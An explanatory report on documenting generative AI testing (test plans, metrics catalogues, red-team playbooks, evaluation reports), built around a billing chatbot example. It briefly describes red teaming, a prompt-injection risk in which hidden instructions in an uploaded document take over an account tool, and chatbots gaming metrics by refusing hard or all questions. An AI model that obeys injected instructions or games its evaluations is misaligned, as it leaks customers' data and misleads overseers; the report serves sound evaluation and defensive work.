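# Test Plans, Metrics Catalogues, Red-Team Playbooks and Evaluation Reports as an Auditable Record for Generative AI

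## What the four records are and where they come from

Generative AI systems, such as chatbots, produce text, images or computer code in response to a request. Organisations that build or buy these systems test them in a process usually called test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Much of the guidance on TEVV comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. NIST's draft guide, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), describes the purpose of TEVV as providing evidence that a system can meet an organisation's goals while keeping its negative effects small.

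Other people can use evidence from testing only if testing teams write it down. They do so in four kinds of record: a test plan, a metrics catalogue, a red-team playbook and an evaluation report.

Suppose an electricity supplier puts a chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions about their bills, and publishes a report that says "The chatbot passed red teaming." Red teaming is structured adversarial testing, in which people or programs try to make a system fail or cause harm. To check the claim, a reader would need to know which version of the chatbot the red team attacked, what the attackers tried, and how many times. The reader would also need to know who decided whether an attack had worked, what result would have counted as failing, and whether the company chose that pass mark before or after it saw the results. A report that says only "passed" is like a checklist with one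 item, and *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) recommends the TEVV-Athlon draft to leaders who rely on checklists.

### The records in outline

The team writes the test plan first, before running any tests. The plan states what the team will test, why, by which methods, and what result the system must reach to pass (the acceptance criterion). The plan's date matters because a company that has already seen the scores can choose a pass mark its system meets.

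The metrics catalogue is a versioned list that defines each measurement. Suppose the electricity supplier claims a privacy score of 98%. The score is a proxy for privacy protection, which is the construct, or the property the company cares about. The catalogue entry should state what the score measures, such as the share of test conversations in which the chatbot did not reveal other customers' details. It should also identify the grader, meaning the person, program or language model that judged each conversation.

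The red-team playbook contains reusable procedures for attacking a system. It specifies who takes part, which families of attack they try, what they may not do, when they stop and how they write up a failure. Without a playbook, two red teams can each test the same chatbot for a week and produce results that nobody can compare.

The evaluation report comes last and covers what the team tested, how, what it found and how far the results apply. It is for people making a decision, such as whether to launch. Someone who has only the report must take on trust the other three records and the run records (the stored logs of each test run).

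### Testing, evaluation, verification and validation

Engineers use the terms testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) loosely, and their usage in AI often conflicts with that in other fields. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for a possible international standard, puts one of these terms above the other three.

Evaluation is any clear, documented way of using numbers or judgement to determine whether, or how far, something meets a set of criteria. An electricity supplier, for example, evaluates chatbots when it compares three vendors' products on price, accuracy and the opinions of its call-centre staff.

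Verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals, and NIST takes both definitions from ISO 9000, an international standard on quality management. Verification checks whether the product meets its specification. If the specification requires the chatbot to refuse questions about an account until the customer logs in, the developers can verify this by asking such questions without logging in. Validation checks whether the product suits its intended use, so whoever does it has to know the users and the setting. The supplier validates its chatbot by finding out whether it solves real customers' billing problems. A chatbot can pass verification but fail validation if, for example, a fifth of the customers write in Polish and the specification doesn't require support for Polish.

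Testing is one of many methods of evaluation. NIST defines it strictly, as determining measurable characteristics by a specified, repeatable procedure. An example is sending the chatbot the same 500 billing questions and counting the answers that match the billing database. Interviewing customers is evaluation but not testing, and by this definition the same is largely true of a hacker who improvises for an afternoon. One good reason to write a playbook is to make red teaming easier for a second team to repeat.

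The definitions of these four terms are not final. When NIST published the TEVV-Athlon draft in August 2026, it listed their meaning first among the points for comment.

### The software-testing inheritance

Test plans and test reports are much older than chatbots. The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, published standard 829 for software test documents in 1983 and revised it in 1998 and 2008. IEEE (1998) specified the form and content of each document but let projects decide which documents they needed. The 1983 edition did not impose any method of configuration management, which means tracking which version of everything is in use. That would be a serious gap for an auditor of a chatbot. By 2008 the standard linked the breadth and depth of the documents to integrity levels, so that more critical software would have more documentation.

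The 2008 edition deliberately calls its form for recording an unexpected result an "anomaly report" rather than a "fault report", because the software may not be at fault. The tester may have run the test wrongly, expected the wrong answer, or read an unclear requirement in one of two possible ways. The term still fits when a second language model grades a chatbot's answers, since all of these problems can still occur and the grader can also make mistakes.

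The international standards series ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 began to replace IEEE 829 in 2013. Part 3 covers documents, and IEEE (2021) describes the current edition's templates as usable with any software development model. The contents list in ISO/IEC/IEEE (2021) would be familiar to people who test AI systems today. It includes a test plan with a risk register, an execution log with dates and times, and an incident report with the originator's view of severity. The test completion report has headings for deviations from the planned testing and for residual risks, those that remain at the end. There is no separate template for a metrics catalogue or for red teaming.

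The metrics catalogue draws more on the science of measurement. NIST's *SI measurement and evaluation* traces the agency's work in this field to the evaluation of automated fingerprint identification in the late 1960s. (The title uses "SI" because a presidential order of September 2026 directed federal agencies to write "superintelligence" instead of "AI", as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.) The catalogue's more direct source is NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. *AI RMF Core* (2023), the chapter that lists the framework's intended outcomes, describes an organisation that has TEVV processes "in place, followed, and documented". The organisation documents its test sets, metrics and tools, and considers whether each metric captures the construct it is meant to measure. It also records the risks that it will not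 or cannot measure, which are easy to leave out, though an outsider may learn more from them than from the scores.

Red teaming came to AI from security work. In *AI Red Teaming*, Spring and Bawa, two officials at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), argue that AI red teaming should be treated as part of AI TEVV, and AI TEVV as part of the TEVV that software engineers have practised for more than four decades. Baksh (2024), in *CISA urges use of traditional software evaluation framework for ‘red-teaming’ AI*, dates their blog post to 26 November 2024. Spring and Bawa make three claims about software in general to counter a common belief that AI is too different from other software for the old framework to fit.

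They argue that software has always had safety risks, citing the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose flawed software led to several deaths in 1986. The flaw was a race condition, in which operations run in the wrong order. Such errors are unpredictable and hard to reproduce. They also argue that ordinary software, too, needs testing for validity and reliability. For example, a car's automated braking has to cope with slick roads and unexpected pedestrians. Finally, they claim that all software is "fundamentally probabilistic". They cite Rice's theorem, which limits what can be proved about programs in general, and a 2021 vulnerability in the web server NGINX, in which changing a byte or so of network input could give an attacker control of a machine.

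The first two claims look right, but the third is weaker than it sounds. Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure for deciding such questions about every program, but engineers do prove things about particular programs. For large AI models, NIST considers formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) "not generally achievable". Variation in a chatbot's answers is usually part of the design, unlike a race condition, which is a defect that engineers can remove.

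Spring and Bawa claim only that the two kinds of TEVV are alike in strategy and operation, and they accept that tools and technical details will differ. For record-keeping, this claim seems correct. Chatbot testers need a plan, a log and a report as much as testers of braking software do, and a company that already runs one testing process gains little by setting up a second. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) adopts CISA's placement of red teaming and recommends pairing it with other testing. It also calls for more than software testers usually attempt, including sustained interaction with diverse users and attention to slow effects such as changes in how people behave.

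In the CISA post, Spring and Bawa define AI red teaming as a third-party evaluation. If our electricity supplier's own staff attacked the chatbot, then it "passed red teaming" in the broad sense but did not undergo red teaming as CISA defines it.

### Why generative AI strains the old forms

A tester of ordinary billing software enters a meter reading and checks the program's output against the amount listed in the test case. A chatbot asked "why is my bill so high?" could give many acceptable answers and many bad ones, too many for a tester to list beforehand. So somebody has to define what makes an answer acceptable, and a grader has to apply the definition. NIST describes the trade-off involved, using user satisfaction as an example. Evaluators can break satisfaction into narrow metrics that a machine can compute, which tends to make results more repeatable but may miss much of what satisfaction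 means, or they can leave it broad and survey the users.

The results are also probabilistic. Suppose the chatbot reveals another customer's details in 1% of attacks of a certain kind, and a red team makes 100 independent attempts. The chance that the team sees no leak is 0.99^100, or about 37%. It would need about 300 attempts to bring that chance below 5%. "No leaks found" therefore means very little without the number of attempts, which the old pass/fail box doesn't record.

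Software engineers normally manage complexity by dividing a program into units, testing each one and then testing how they work together. This method works poorly for generative AI. A language model's behaviour is hard to predict, so nobody can reason confidently about its effect on the components around it, and its training data may be unavailable or too large to review. NIST adds that the components of many AI systems influence one another in networks, without the layers that make unit testing informative.

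The electricity company probably rents its language model from a developer, perhaps through a reseller. The company knows its customers but cannot see inside the model, and the developer, which knows the model well, has little idea what the company does with it. If the developer replaces the model with a newer one, last month's results no longer apply to the chatbot in use. Even without a replacement, results become outdated as customers and attackers change their habits. NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof in support of a security model of continuous monitoring and updating. The proof extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. On this view, a pass shows only that the system met the test's criteria on the date it was tested.

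*How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, drew on a December 2024 workshop and concluded that evaluation methods had not kept pace with AI. More than a year later, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* said that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations were "only beginning to emerge".

### The model and the system

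Many misleading test claims come from confusing the model with the system. The model is the trained network that turns input into output. The system is everything the customer uses: the model, its system prompt (the company's standing instructions), the account lookup tool, the documents the model can search, the filters on its answers and all the settings. In a test record, "the system under test" should mean the exact configuration the team tested.

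NIST gives the example of an organisation that sets out to assess a system's security but examines only the model. Its findings would not reflect the system's security because they would leave out the infrastructure. In the electricity supplier's case, the model's developer may publish excellent red-team results that all come from a bare model with no access to anybody's account. Once the supplier connects the account tool, an attacker has something to steal. Testing only the model can also understate a system's security, since a model that fails badly by itself may do acceptably behind a good filter. The developer's results are therefore useful background for the supplier's own tests, but they can't replace them.

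### What makes a record auditable

*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) distinguishes audits from auditability. An audit is a systematic, independent, evidence-based evaluation of whether something complies with standards, rules or ethical guidelines. Auditability is a property of the thing being audited and the processes around it that makes an audit possible. The paper also describes the related idea of "reviewability", which combines rigorous documentation with access to the system's logs. Applied to test records, these ideas lead to four requirements.

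Somebody has to make the record during the test. A log a program writes as the test runs is better evidence than a summary an engineer reconstructs the week before an audit, by which time they know which results would be convenient.

The record also needs versions. If a team changes its definition of a successful attack partway through testing, the record should keep both definitions and the date of the change. Otherwise, the early and late results will look comparable when they are not. The record must also be attributable, so that an auditor knows whom to question. The ISO/IEC/IEEE templates provide for both needs by including a unique identifier, the issuing organisation, the approval authority and a change history in the information common to all test documents.

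Last, the record should be complete enough for a competent stranger to repeat the work. Besides the test results and deviations, *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, includes a minimum record from which a reviewer can reconstruct why the organisation accepted the system. Repeating tests on a chatbot will rarely produce the same sentences, so the stranger should expect only a similar failure rate. If the supplier has withdrawn the model, the tests can't be repeated, and the auditor can check only the inputs, outputs, configuration and grades that the team stored.

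## What a test plan for a generative AI system contains

In a test plan, a team commits itself before it has seen any results. To write one, the team settles about a dozen matters, which come in a fairly natural order. It needs to know what it wants to measure and why before it can set a meaningful pass mark, and it needs a pass mark before it can choose a sample size.

NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework (AI 200-2) follows a similar order. Marks lists its four stages as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure" and "synthesize and interrogate". An organisation sets out its objectives, builds an assessment to suit them, runs it, and then works out what the results mean for its decision. The first two stages produce most of the test plan. The assessment, which NIST calls a TEVV-Athlon, uses Events and Tools to produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts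 the organisation wants to measure. For the electricity supplier with the billing chatbot, privacy protection might be a Block, a week of red-team attacks might be an Event, and a program that searches transcripts for account numbers might be a Tool.

The draft includes an example TEVV-Athlon and practical guidance on running one. NIST deliberately left out a standard list of tests because AI systems and their uses vary so much. A team that adopts the framework therefore still has to write its own plan entries. NIST took comments until 6 October 2026 and does not appear to have published a revision since.

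### Intended use and the decision at stake

The supplier's plan might begin: "The chatbot answers billing questions from household customers who have logged in to our website. The tests will help us decide whether to open it to all customers on 1 March."

Test plans often leave out the decision that the tests are meant to inform. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026), a step-by-step protocol for planning and reporting AI evaluations, observes that many evaluations start from what to measure and never state their purpose clearly. Without a clear purpose, teams tend to test whatever is easy to test. A team may run a well-known benchmark (a fixed set of questions with a scoring method), get a good score, and still not know whether the score is a reason to launch.

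The purpose also affects the choice of measure. *Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), gives the example of hiring software. An employer who worries about missing strong candidates needs a different measure from one who mainly wants to filter out unqualified people.

The Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1, 2024) of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* lists many voluntary actions that can help in describing a system's intended use. It recommends that organisations consider whether the use is internal or external and narrow or broad, and which data sources the system draws on. It also recommends that they work out the acceptable context of use with experts in the field, record their assumptions and cover foreseeable misuse. For example, some customers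 will ask the supplier's chatbot for legal advice about a debt, even if it isn't intended for that.

### The system under test

Next, the team writes down the exact configuration it will test, from the model version to the filters. For a rented model, it should also name the company that runs it. The International Network warns that providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example because they accept shorter inputs or use quantisation (storing the model's numbers at lower precision to save computing power). It suggests trying a few test items first and comparing the results with the developer's published scores to catch a badly configured copy early.

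If the supplier's developers notice a bad answer on the third day of testing and improve the system prompt without telling the testers, the results will come from two versions of the chatbot, and their average won't accurately describe either version. The team can avoid this by freezing the configuration until testing ends. If it can't freeze a rented model, it can at least store the model version in every run record.

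### Risks, including those the team will not test

The Generative AI Profile defines twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. They make a useful coverage list. The team goes through all twelve and writes something against each, even if it is only a reason for doing nothing. The supplier's list might look like this:

| Risk category | Concern for the billing chatbot | Entry in the plan |
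|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) information or capabilities | Help with making weapons | Not tested; rely on the developer's tests of the same model version |
| Confabulation (confident false statements) | Wrong amounts, invented tariffs | Compare answers with the billing database |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | A harmful reply to a customer in despair about a debt | Test conversations written with a debt charity |
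| Data privacy | Another customer's details in an answer | Automated tests and red teaming |
| Environmental impacts | Energy use | Not tested; no figures from the developer |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Worse answers for customers who write in Polish | Same questions in both languages |
| Human-AI configuration | Customers who trust a wrong answer | Trial with real customers |
| Information integrity | Misleading claims about energy prices | Small expert review |
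| Information security | Hidden instructions in an uploaded document that take over the account tool | Red teaming |
| Intellectual property | Copied text | Not tested; low risk accepted by the head of legal |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Abusive images | Not applicable, as the chatbot produces only text |
| Value chain and component integration | A reseller's unannounced change of model | Version check before every run |

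When an organisation leaves a risk unmeasured, the profile recommends that it explain why, and gives technological limits and lack of resources as possible reasons. A bare "not tested" doesn't do this. A fuller entry might read:

> We have not measured environmental impacts because the developer publishes no figure for energy use per answer and we have no other evidence. The head of operations accepted this omission on 12 January. Procurement will ask the developer again before the contract renewal in September.

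The entry records the reason, the substitute evidence (here, none), the person who accepted the gap and a date for reviewing it. Without the row, an auditor couldn't tell whether the team had considered energy use and set it aside or had never thought of it. One of the four questions Marks would ask before relying on any evaluation is "What didn't we test?", and such entries record the answer before testing begins.

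Relying on the developer's tests is more reasonable for some risks than for others. The supplier's account tool adds nothing to the model's knowledge of chemistry, so the developer's results on weapons probably apply to the chatbot too. They would apply less well if the supplier had fine-tuned the model (trained it further on its own data), because fine-tuning can weaken safety controls. The developer's results are close to useless for privacy, which the account tool affects most.

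NIST limited the list to risks with an evidence base in mid-2024 and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. None of its twelve categories covers wrong actions by the system. If the chatbot can set up a payment plan or change a customer's tariff, the supplier should add a thirteenth row for them.

### Requirements and constructs

A risk like "data privacy" is too vague to test, so the team turns it into one or more requirements, such as "The chatbot does not reveal account information to anyone who has not logged in to that account", and gives each an identifier to use in later records. Without a requirement, the team can't tell whether a result, such as the chatbot being curt in 3 of 200 conversations, is a pass or a failure.

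Many requirements contain a word that needs a definition. In "The chatbot answers billing questions accurately", that word is "accurately", which names the construct, or the quality to be measured. The International Network advises evaluators to give a precise working definition, state what it excludes, and measure any components separately. Accuracy about bills has at least three components: finding the right account data, applying the right tariff and doing the sum. A chatbot that does the sum correctly but uses last year's tariff will give wrong answers, and developers can't tell from a single accuracy score which component to fix.

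Poorly defined constructs are common even in published benchmarks. A 2021 analysis by Blodgett and others, cited by Carro and colleagues, examined four benchmarks for fairness in language processing and found severe weaknesses in how all four defined what they measured. Automated grading adds to the problem because it favours narrow metrics. The International Network therefore wants evaluators to treat automated grading as an explicit design choice and to check the grader against human judgements on a representative sample.

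### Methods and the evaluation protocol

The team then chooses a method for each requirement. If the plan doesn't assign methods, the team usually ends up running a benchmark, because benchmarks are inexpensive to run. NIST's profile cautions that current methods of testing before deployment may not match the conditions of real use, and that a good result on a professional licensing exam doesn't guarantee that a system is valid or reliable in that profession. Attempts to break a system's safeguards may also fail to assess its reliability systematically. Field tests with large groups of users can estimate how likely a harm is in practice, which a benchmark can't. The TEVV-Athlon draft, according to Marks, recommends several complementary methods for much the same reason.

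For automated tests, the plan needs an evaluation protocol, the full set of procedures for giving the model test items and scoring its answers. NIST's draft *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2, January 2026) is for technical staff who run such tests, and the International Network's guidance builds on it. Both cover the protocol at length because a score depends on the protocol as well as the model.

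The protocol should fix the wording and format of the prompts, as well as the sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. Even at a temperature of zero, answers can vary because of how the provider processes requests in batches. Many models also have a setting for reasoning effort, the amount of working-out they do before answering. More effort generally improves performance but costs more. If a team tests a chatbot at high effort and launches it at low effort, the test results will usually overstate how well it performs for customers.

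The plan should limit which tools the model can use during the test. A model with internet access may find the benchmark's answers online, and the International Network recommends disabling access where the task doesn't need it. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* notes that, for agents (systems that take a series of actions by themselves), the NIST draft also covers the scaffolding (the software that connects a model to its tools), the conditions for stopping, and the budget in time, money and tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). If nobody records the token budget, a reader can't tell whether an agent was unable to do a task or ran out of tokens halfway through. The team also has to decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on, and justify the choice. The supplier can easily justify leaving them on, because customers will always use the chatbot that way.

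Deciding how hard the testers should try to get the best out of the model is more difficult. The International Network calls this effort capability elicitation, and NIST calls it performance optimisation. A developer who wants to know whether a model could help a hacker has to try hard, because a clumsy prompt would make the model look safer than it is. The supplier wants to know how well the chatbot answers ordinary customers, who write clumsy prompts, so it shouldn't tidy up their questions. It may improve the system prompt as much as it likes, since that ships with the product.

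Any such tuning can spoil the test. A team that adjusts its prompt until the chatbot does well on 500 questions has learned little about question 501. The International Network describes this as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and recommends splitting the items into three separate sets:

- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five items, for trying things out by hand
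- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, for improving prompts and settings
- an evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which the team doesn't look at until the tuning is over.

With 500 questions, the supplier might use 5, 370 and 125. The last set is rather small for the final evaluation. If the chatbot gets about 95% of the 125 right, the margin of error is roughly four percentage points either way. The network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the sets matters more. A supplier that is only adjusting a system prompt could reasonably tune on 100 questions and keep the rest for evaluation. Whatever the split, the team should record each change it tried, why it tried it and what happened. Without that record, nobody can judge whether the final set-up was tested fairly or just happened to score best out of sixty attempts.

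The protocol also specifies how many times the model attempts each item. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the draft should make repeated runs a basic requirement instead of an adjustable setting. Two systems can both score 70%, one because it always fails the same 30% of tasks and the other because it fails unpredictably. Developers can send the first system's problem tasks to a person, but they can't tell in advance which tasks the second will fail. The comment draws on a study of 14 models over more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task, which found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. The study used few benchmarks and models from early 2024 to late 2025, so its finding may not hold for current systems, but the argument for repetition doesn't depend on it.

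Repeating questions reduces how many different ones the supplier can ask. With a budget for grading 2,000 answers, it can ask 2,000 questions once or 400 questions five times. More questions generally give a better estimate of average accuracy, while more repeats show whether the system fails on the same questions each time. The plan should follow from the decision the results will inform, and a team with money for only one of these options has to say which it needs.

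### Acceptance criteria and sample sizes

NIST's profile recommends that organisations set minimum thresholds for performance and review them as part of the "go/no-go" decision on deployment, but it leaves the numbers to them. A sensible basis is the performance of whatever the system will replace. If the supplier's call-centre staff state the right amount in 96% of calls, a pass mark of 95% means accepting a slightly worse service, and the supplier should acknowledge this in the plan.

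An average can hide poor performance for one group of users. Suppose 10% of customers write in Polish, and the chatbot answers 97% of English questions correctly but only 77% of Polish ones. Its overall accuracy is 95%, so it passes. A separate criterion for each language would catch the problem. Some criteria also have to be paired. A chatbot that refuses every question never leaks anything, so the supplier needs to set a minimum rate of useful answers as well as a maximum rate of leaks.

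The criterion determines the sample size. The 300 leak-free attempts calculated earlier are enough to rule out a leak rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. To rule out a rate of 0.1% or more, the red team needs about 3,000.

"No leaks in 300 attempts" is also a strict pass mark. A chatbot with a true leak rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, would fail that test 78% of the time. If the test instead used 2,000 attempts and allowed up to 12 leaks, the same chatbot would pass about 79% of the time, and one with a leak rate of 1% would pass only about 4% of the time. The International Network recommends using this kind of calculation, called power analysis, to choose the number of test items. Teams that skip it usually pick a round number and then find that their test can't distinguish an acceptable system from an unacceptable one.

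All of this assumes that the attempts are independent. Three hundred rewordings of one trick are closer to one attempt than to 300, so the plan should require varied attempts, not just many of them.

### People and schedule

The plan names who will write the test items, run the tests, grade the answers and review the results. Developers who test their own chatbot tend to ask it the sort of questions they built it to answer. NIST recommends that people who carry out structured feedback exercises, including red teaming, not be directly involved in developing the same model. It also suggests that risk measurement plans consider the biases of the people involved, including confirmation bias, groupthink and "funding bias".

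Independence also protects the test questions. In July 2026, NIST (2026) set out its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme, in which some participants supply private datasets and others supply models. NIST runs the models on the data in a closed environment, so developers can't train on the test questions. At launch, the programme had only three tests and results from one model, so it is of little direct use to an electricity supplier. But the supplier can copy the idea cheaply by having call-centre staff write the evaluation questions and keep them from the developers.

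The schedule should leave time for small trial runs, which often reveal broken graders and missing logs, and for fixing and retesting after a failure. If testing ends on Friday and the launch is on Monday, the team will act only on disastrous failures. For highly capable models, NIST wants developers to have a test plan and a response policy before development begins, and to evaluate periodically whether the model may misuse CBRN information or offensive cyber capabilities. The profile also recommends a document retention policy for the history of TEVV, and the plan is a good place to state how long the team will keep its run records.

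### Conditions for retesting

The easiest way to write the conditions for retesting is to list the assumptions behind the test results. The supplier assumed a certain model version and system prompt, an account tool that can only read data, and household customers. A change in any of these should trigger a retest. NIST recommends reassessing risks after fine-tuning, after connecting a model to a new collection of documents, and when an organisation deploys a third-party model for a use that the initial testing didn't cover. It also recommends warning systems that detect use in a new domain, where the old assumptions may no longer hold.

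Without conditions for retesting, each change looks too small to justify a new round of tests. After a year of small changes, the supplier's report no longer describes the chatbot in use.

The test plan should reserve some unused questions for retesting after a failure. If the chatbot gets 20 questions wrong and the developers correct those 20 answers, it will pass the same test next time even if they haven't solved the underlying problem.

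### Who may stop a release

NIST's profile recommends that testers share their results with the people who can approve a release. It also recommends a plan for halting the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk, and specific criteria for deactivating one already in use. It doesn't specify who should have these powers, and many organisations don't either. Typically, testers then report a failed criterion and several managers express concern, but the system launches on the advertised date because nobody involved has the authority to stop it.

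The plan should name the person who decides whether the system launches, preferably someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch, and state who can overrule them. It should also set out that person's options. For risks within the organisation's tolerance, the profile suggests documenting the trade-offs and considering a staged release. The supplier could, for example, open the chatbot to 1% of its customers for a month. The organisation should reduce, transfer or avoid risks beyond its tolerance. If a manager launches the system despite a failed criterion, the record should contain that manager's name and reasons, a requirement that often makes people reconsider.

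### Preregistration

A plan stored on the team's own server proves little, because the team can edit it. Medicine and psychology use preregistration to address a similar problem. Before collecting any data, researchers upload their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis to a repository that records the date. Readers can later compare the published study with the plan.

Carro and colleagues adapt this practice to AI. Their protocol has six phases: goals, evaluation design, project plan, data collection, data analysis, and conclusions. The team registers its plan at the end of the third phase, after fixing the purpose, the success criteria, the methods and the reasons for choosing them, and how it will analyse the data. It can make the registration public or share it only with an auditor or review board. At the end of the sixth phase, the team files its final report alongside the plan and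 explains every deviation from it.

The International Network describes a stricter version, in which evaluators review and approve both the experiments and draft reports of the results before they start setting up the model for testing. The supplier would therefore write the results table in advance and leave the cells empty. This is good practice because it makes it awkward to later drop a row that seemed essential during planning.

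Suppose the supplier registers a test of 400 questions with a pass mark of 95%, and the chatbot gets 376 right, or 94%. While checking the failures, the team finds that 20 questions used an out-of-date tariff, so their official answers were wrong. The graders had marked the chatbot wrong on 12 of these. Without the 20 questions, the score is 368 out of 380, or 96.8%, and the chatbot passes. Dropping the questions is probably right, but the team found the problem only after the chatbot had failed the test, and only by checking the answers marked wrong. The deviation log should contain what the team planned, what it did and why, who approved the change, whether that person had already seen the results, and both scores. An auditor may then ask whether anyone also checked the questions the chatbot got right.

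A dishonest team could run its tests first and register the plan afterwards. Carro and colleagues reply that registration invites feedback, and that even a small change requested by an auditor is hard to make once a study is finished. This safeguard works only if someone outside the team reads the plan in time, because a private registration that nobody reviews establishes little more than a date.

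Most of the evidence for preregistration comes from other fields, where it tends to reduce false positives, according to Carro and colleagues. Their paper applies the protocol to six cases, but five of these were existing studies. The cases show that the template can describe many kinds of evaluation, but they can't show that registering a plan beforehand changes what evaluators report. Still, the incentives in AI are similar to those in drug trials, and it would be surprising if developers who choose which benchmarks to publish were unaffected by them.

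Carro and colleagues argue that preregistration allows exploration and changes of plan but makes them visible. They are answering the common objection that exploratory work cannot be preregistered, because nobody knows beforehand how a new chatbot will fail and a red team that only carries out attacks from a list will miss whatever isn't on it. A plan can label one part confirmatory, with fixed questions and pass marks, and another part exploratory, with no pass mark. If the exploratory part suggests that the chatbot does badly with customers who have two meters, the team can write 200 new questions about two-meter households to test whether it does.

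This answer is convincing for data analysis and mostly convincing for red teaming. A red team can't register attacks it hasn't invented yet, but it can register its hours, scope, definition of a successful attack and stopping rule. The label also matters more for favourable results than for unfavourable ones. If an improvised attack makes the chatbot reveal a stranger's address, the supplier has a problem whether or not anyone registered the attack. But the strength of a claim that attacks rarely succeed depends on how many the team tried and when it decided to stop.

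## How a metrics catalogue defines each measurement

Two competent testers could apply a seemingly precise pass mark, such as "fewer than 1% of attacks make the chatbot reveal another customer's details", to the same transcripts and disagree about whether the chatbot passed. One might count every message as an attack while the other counts whole conversations, or their graders might make different mistakes. A metrics catalogue settles such questions in advance. Each test plan can then cite an entry by its identifier and version, and readers of the results can look up what the number means.

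### The fields of an entry

An entry needs about eleven fields. The table fills them in for two measurements that the electricity supplier would want, with invented figures.

| Field | Factual error | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier and version | FACT-01, version 2.0 | ASR-01, version 1.1 |
| Construct | Accuracy about bills: amounts, dates and tariffs | Resistance to people who want another customer's account details |
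| Formula | Answers with at least one false statement ÷ answers given | Successful attempts ÷ valid attempts; also goals with at least one success ÷ goals tried |
| Unit of analysis | One answer to one question | One attempt (a whole conversation), grouped by goal |
| Denominator | Questions the chatbot answered; report refusals separately | Attempts that received a reply; report errors separately |
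| Grader and its measured error | A program checks amounts against the billing database and a language model checks the rest; together they miss 6% of wrong answers and wrongly flag 2% of right ones | A language model; sensitivity 0.90 on 100 staged leaks, specificity 0.95 on 200 harmless replies |
| Data | 400 questions from call-centre staff, hidden from the developers | 50 goals from the red team, 20 attempts at each |
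| Uncertainty method | 95% interval from resampling questions | 95% interval from resampling whole goals; an exact upper bound if nothing succeeds |
| Valid uses | Comparing versions of the chatbot for logged-in households | Comparing versions under the same goals and number of attempts; not comparison with other companies' rates |
| Known ways to game it | Refusing hard questions; vague answers without amounts | Choosing easy goals; stopping early; refusing everything |
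| Owner | Head of customer service | Head of security |

The owner approves changes to the definition and answers questions about it. Most of the other fields are there because someone could change the result by measuring differently, without changing the chatbot. Suppose the chatbot gets 20 of the 400 billing questions wrong and refuses to answer 100. Its error rate is 5% if all the questions are counted, or 6.7% if only the answered ones are. FACT-01 counts only answered questions, because otherwise the developers could improve the score by making the chatbot refuse more often.

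The US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office published a set of test and evaluation frameworks in May 2024. They cover models, the people who work with them, systems integration and operational use (CDAO, 2024). For each measure, they include how to take it, why it matters and what to ask. The supplier's table has no field for what to ask, and it would be worth adding one. For FACT-01, for example, the field could contain "Has any tariff changed since staff wrote the questions?" However, the frameworks have only one heading for how to take a measure, so authors must remember to include the denominator and the grader's error. Authors often forget both, so each should have its own field.

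A mistake in the construct field undermines the fields below it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, lists two relevant threats to validity. A test can leave out part of the construct, as FACT-01 would if none of its questions concerned households with two meters. A score can also reflect something irrelevant to the construct, such as whether the chatbot writes dates in the format the grading program expects.

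Attack tests have the same problem. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts that an earlier study had used to test language models. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how subscriptions to adult websites work. Any reasonable reading of the providers' policies would allow a model to answer both. The earlier study also reported success rates above 80% for its ten prompts about political activities, but Chouldechova and colleagues judged only one of those prompts a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two acceptable.

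### What an attack success rate counts

Suppose the supplier's red team picks 50 goals, such as obtaining a named neighbour's address, and makes 20 attempts at each. Of the 1,000 attempts, 100 end in errors such as timeouts. The grader marks 45 attempts as successes, and these fall on 20 of the 50 goals. The attack success rate is then:

- 4.5% of attempts (45 of 1,000)
- 5.0% of valid attempts (45 of 900)
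- 40% of goals (20 of 50).

The supplier could publish the 4.5% and a critic could publish the 40%, and neither would have made an arithmetical mistake.

The small gap between 4.5% and 5.0% comes from the errors. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Red Teaming using Attack Library Report*, the documentation for a commercial testing tool, describes a rate that excludes attacks ending in errors. Excluding them is sensible if the errors are random network faults, since those attacks never reached the chatbot. But if the supplier's safety filter returns an error when it blocks an attack, the rate leaves out the filter's successes. The entry should therefore define what counts as an error, and the team should report how many there were.

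The much larger gap, between 5% and 40%, comes from counting goals instead of attempts. The Palo Alto Networks tool runs each attack prompt several times but counts it only once, even if it succeeds repeatedly. If each of the supplier's goals were a single prompt, the tool would report about 40%. Chouldechova and colleagues find that published attack success rates generally count goals too, despite the name, and that studies differ in how many attempts they allow per goal.

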